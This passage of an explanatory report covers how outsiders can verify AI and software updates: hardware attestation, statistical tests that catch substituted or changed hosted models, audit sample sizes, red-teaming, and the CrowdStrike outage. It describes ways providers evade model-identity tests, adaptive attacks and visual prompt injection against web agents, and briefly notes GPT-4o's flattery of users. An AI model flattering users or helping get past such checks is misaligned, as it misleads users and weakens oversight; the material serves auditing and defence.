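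To run a secret version for one user, Apple would have to bypass its own hardware protections or list the version in a public log. It promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant updates are available, if that is sooner. Until then, outsiders may know that a version exists but be unable to study it. Afterward, they can run it on a Mac with Apple's tools. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on the servers.

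Published software can still be hard to understand. Tsai (2024), a blogger who collected reactions to the announcement, quotes Jeff Johnson's objection that most of the code is closed source, so researchers would have to reverse-engineer almost everything. Apple later released the source code for some security components, but not the whole system. Users also have to trust Apple's chips, since Apple designs the hardware that signs the attestation.

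Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, allowed less outside checking at first. Google wrote that an external auditor had validated the design of the first release. It also said it planned to add more attestation mechanisms to allow deeper independent checks. The security company NCC Group (2025) included the service's transparency log in its review. Such a review covers the system as it was at the time, while a log can also cover every later release.

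Providers of other hosted models could use attestation too. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without its protected mode. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected mode reduced the chip's total output by less than 3%, though users waited 16% longer for the first word. If OpenAI had published hashes of its GPT-4o versions and run the model in protected mode, customers could have confirmed that the April 2025 rollback restored the old weights without seeing them. Customers also need to know what the software around a model does, so Cai and colleagues recommend making that software open source.

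| Evidence | What it establishes | Whom one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed update | Someone with the key approved this exact file | The company, to guard the key and describe the file honestly |
| Version number | The device reports this version | Whoever controls the software that reports it |
| Public log | The company listed this version and has not rewritten the list | Researchers, to compare copies of the log and study the releases |
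| Attestation | A particular device is running this version | The chipmaker, and whoever guards the hardware |

### Testing a hosted model by its answers

Without attestation, a customer can only study a hosted model's answers. Models generate text partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ even if the model has not changed. Testers therefore compare large numbers of answers.

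Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential early test. They ran published Llama weights themselves as a reference, sent the same 25 prompts to companies selling access to those models, and counted how often two answers had the same token in the same position. The distance between the two sources is

average matches within the reference + average matches within the API − 2 × average matches between them

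Suppose two reference answers match in 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer match in only 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. It should be close to zero if both sources run the same model in the same way. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 12 or more, the tester concludes that the sources differ.

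The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against altered models, using an average of ten answers per prompt. The altered models included compressed ones, which store their weights less precisely. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each audit cost less than $1.

A provider can evade the test fairly easily. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model. Asking the model to identify itself is even less reliable, because the provider can tell it in the system prompt to give another model's name.

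Honest providers may run the same model with different settings, which makes a substitute model harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, shifts all the scores together, whereas a substitute model adds a few very unusual answers. The test corrects for the general shift, then counts the answers that still score more than three standard deviations above the expected score. It raises an alarm when the count out of 200 answers exceeds a threshold of five to eight, depending on the set-up.

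The researchers tested it on 16 combinations of claimed model, substitute and request settings, with the substitute answering 10% of requests. In 13 of them, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time using 200 requests. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services. When the researchers adapted Model Equality Testing to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it never detected a 10% substitution.

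The new test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one set-up, it detected the older release no more than 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted. Customers could have the same difficulty confirming an update or rollback, which also replaces a model with a closely related one. The test requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or ChatGPT.

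*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check, without the model's weights, whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. The test compares the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. It makes five simple requests 50 times each, such as to pick from a set of numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can identify them. For the four models the researchers examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost under five cents. But it can also flag a reseller that has changed only the settings, and it cannot check the developer's own API, because that is the standard of comparison.

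Resellers are worth checking because a customer who receives a different model also misses the developer's corrections. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model listings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers warn that a service that passes once may later switch models.

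### Watching for unannounced changes

*From Models to Services* (2026) notes that statistical tests of a closed model can only compare its API's answers with earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by repeatedly sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model assigns to its most likely first tokens. In their experiments, the average probabilities shifted noticeably after as little as one step of further training. They checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found over 35 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with this method would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

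Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, revealed these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can then noticeably alter how often it gives each one. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only tests.

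These methods can detect a change but can't identify its cause, which might be a retrained model, a new system prompt or different hardware. They can also miss a change to a separate safety classifier, such as the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, because the model's answer to a harmless prompt like "x" would stay the same. To check a classifier, an auditor has to send requests that the classifier should block.

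Checks can be much stronger if the provider cooperates. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the starting number that determines a model's random choices. Over 98% of tokens then match exactly, and the researchers could detect a heavily compressed model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. The checker needs a copy of the weights, so only the developer or an auditor it trusts with them could check a closed model. Developers would also benefit from such checks. *DiFR* cites a bug that made Claude's answers worse for weeks before Anthropic discovered it.

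*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes that providers commit in advance to a configuration, including hidden prompts, and later prove that their computations matched it. Such cryptographic proofs can keep the weights secret, but they have been slow. Karvonen and colleagues describe one system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights, and a model makes about one pass for every token it writes.

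### How many trials a claim needs

Even perfect proof that a company installed the announced change says nothing about its effect. Suppose a new filter fails on a share p of requests, and an auditor tries n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

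Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can conclude that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 475 in total to support the 1% bound. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time would need evidence on at least this scale.

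The bound covers only the kind of request the auditor sampled. If one request in 1,000 concerns biology, a random sample of 300 will probably contain none, and a clean result would give the auditor almost no information about the biology filter. The auditor would have to sample biology requests separately.

Attackers are a bigger problem because they do not choose requests at random. Suppose a filter blocks all but one of 100,000 ways to phrase a dangerous request. An auditor who tries 300 of them at random has a 99.7% chance of missing the one that works. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

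### Red-teaming and incident data

Red-teaming means having people or programs search for failures as an attacker would. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks is a poor substitute, because the defence may have been built to stop those attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that defences tested only against such a list should not count as robust. The paper's automated attacker, which learned from its earlier attempts, defeated one published defence on every request in a standard test set.

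*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which attackers try to mislead AI agents with pop-ups on web pages. The attackers know how each defence works and can revise an attack over up to ten rounds, using the results of earlier rounds.

A red team proves that a defence has a weakness by getting through it, but a team that fails may have missed one. A useful report therefore states how long the testers worked, what skills they had and what they knew about the system. The US government's tests of Fable 5's safeguards became public only through Anthropic's summary, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how thorough the tests were.

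Incident data can show whether harm fell in ordinary use, where attackers and careless users behave in ways testers didn't expect. Insurance claims provided this evidence for the Hyundai and Kia update. AI misuse rarely leaves such complete records. A victim may not know a criminal used a model, and a provider that sees fewer suspicious requests can't easily tell whether attackers gave up, moved to another model or learned to hide. Outsiders also need to compare incident counts with a measure of use, such as miles driven or requests answered, because a product that gains users may have more incidents even as it becomes safer.

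### Inspecting a physical part

An inspector can often see whether a car has a physical part, so outsiders can check a change by inspecting a random sample. If 300 cars chosen at random from a list all have the anti-theft sleeve, probably no more than about 1% of the cars on the list lack it. A larger fleet doesn't require a larger sample, so at a hypothetical $100 per visit, the inspection would cost $30,000 whether the manufacturer had sold 100,000 cars or seven million. The inspector has to choose the cars, because dealers may offer the ones they know they have fixed.

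Undoing a physical retrofit requires removing the part from each unit, which takes time and usually leaves traces. But a company can reverse a software change across its whole fleet in minutes, then restore it before the next test. A reliable log provides a much more precise record than a part does, including the exact software version on each device and the time of every change. Without a log, an outsider may never learn that the change was reversed.

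Seeing a part doesn't prove that it is genuine or that it works. The men accused of smuggling Super Micro servers allegedly fooled inspectors with replicas, and nobody has published a measurement of the zinc sleeve's effect on theft. Apple combines physical and digital checks for its Private Cloud Compute servers. It takes high-resolution images of their components, seals the servers and activates a switch that detects tampering. Its staff check the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Each server must go through this process before it receives the certificate that users' phones check for.

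### When the update itself does the damage

Being able to update millions of devices quickly also makes it possible to break them quickly. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends frequent updates that tell its Falcon software which signs of an attack to look for. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike had released the update relying on tests from March. The Hacker News (2024) attributes the crash mainly to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The update required 21 but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read memory it should not have accessed.

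CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again before they could download the correction. A guide by Aspire Technology Solutions (2024) explained how to start these computers in Windows safe mode and repair them by hand. Some owners also needed a recovery key. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

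Checking a signature would not have prevented the outage, because the faulty file came from CrowdStrike. A staged release would have limited it. If the company had first sent the update to 1% of the computers and watched them for an hour, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists additional deployment stages and acceptance checks among the changes the company made afterwards.

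A staged release works best for faults that appear immediately. It may miss one like GPT-4o's flattery, which users in a small trial seemed to like. Staging also delays urgent repairs for users in later groups, so a company may reasonably move faster when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

An attacker who can't forge a signature may try to install an older, signed version with a known flaw. A minimum version number, as in Petrie's design for chip licences, prevents these downgrades but can also block a legitimate rollback. The manufacturer can still roll back by signing the older code again under a higher number, provided the code doesn't contain the flaw the minimum was meant to keep out.

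Insiders can also misuse their access. Chauvin and colleagues list three occasions in 2025 when Grok ran on X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Requiring a second person to approve each change would make it harder for one employee to alter the prompt alone, and a public log of system prompts would let outsiders see what had changed and when.
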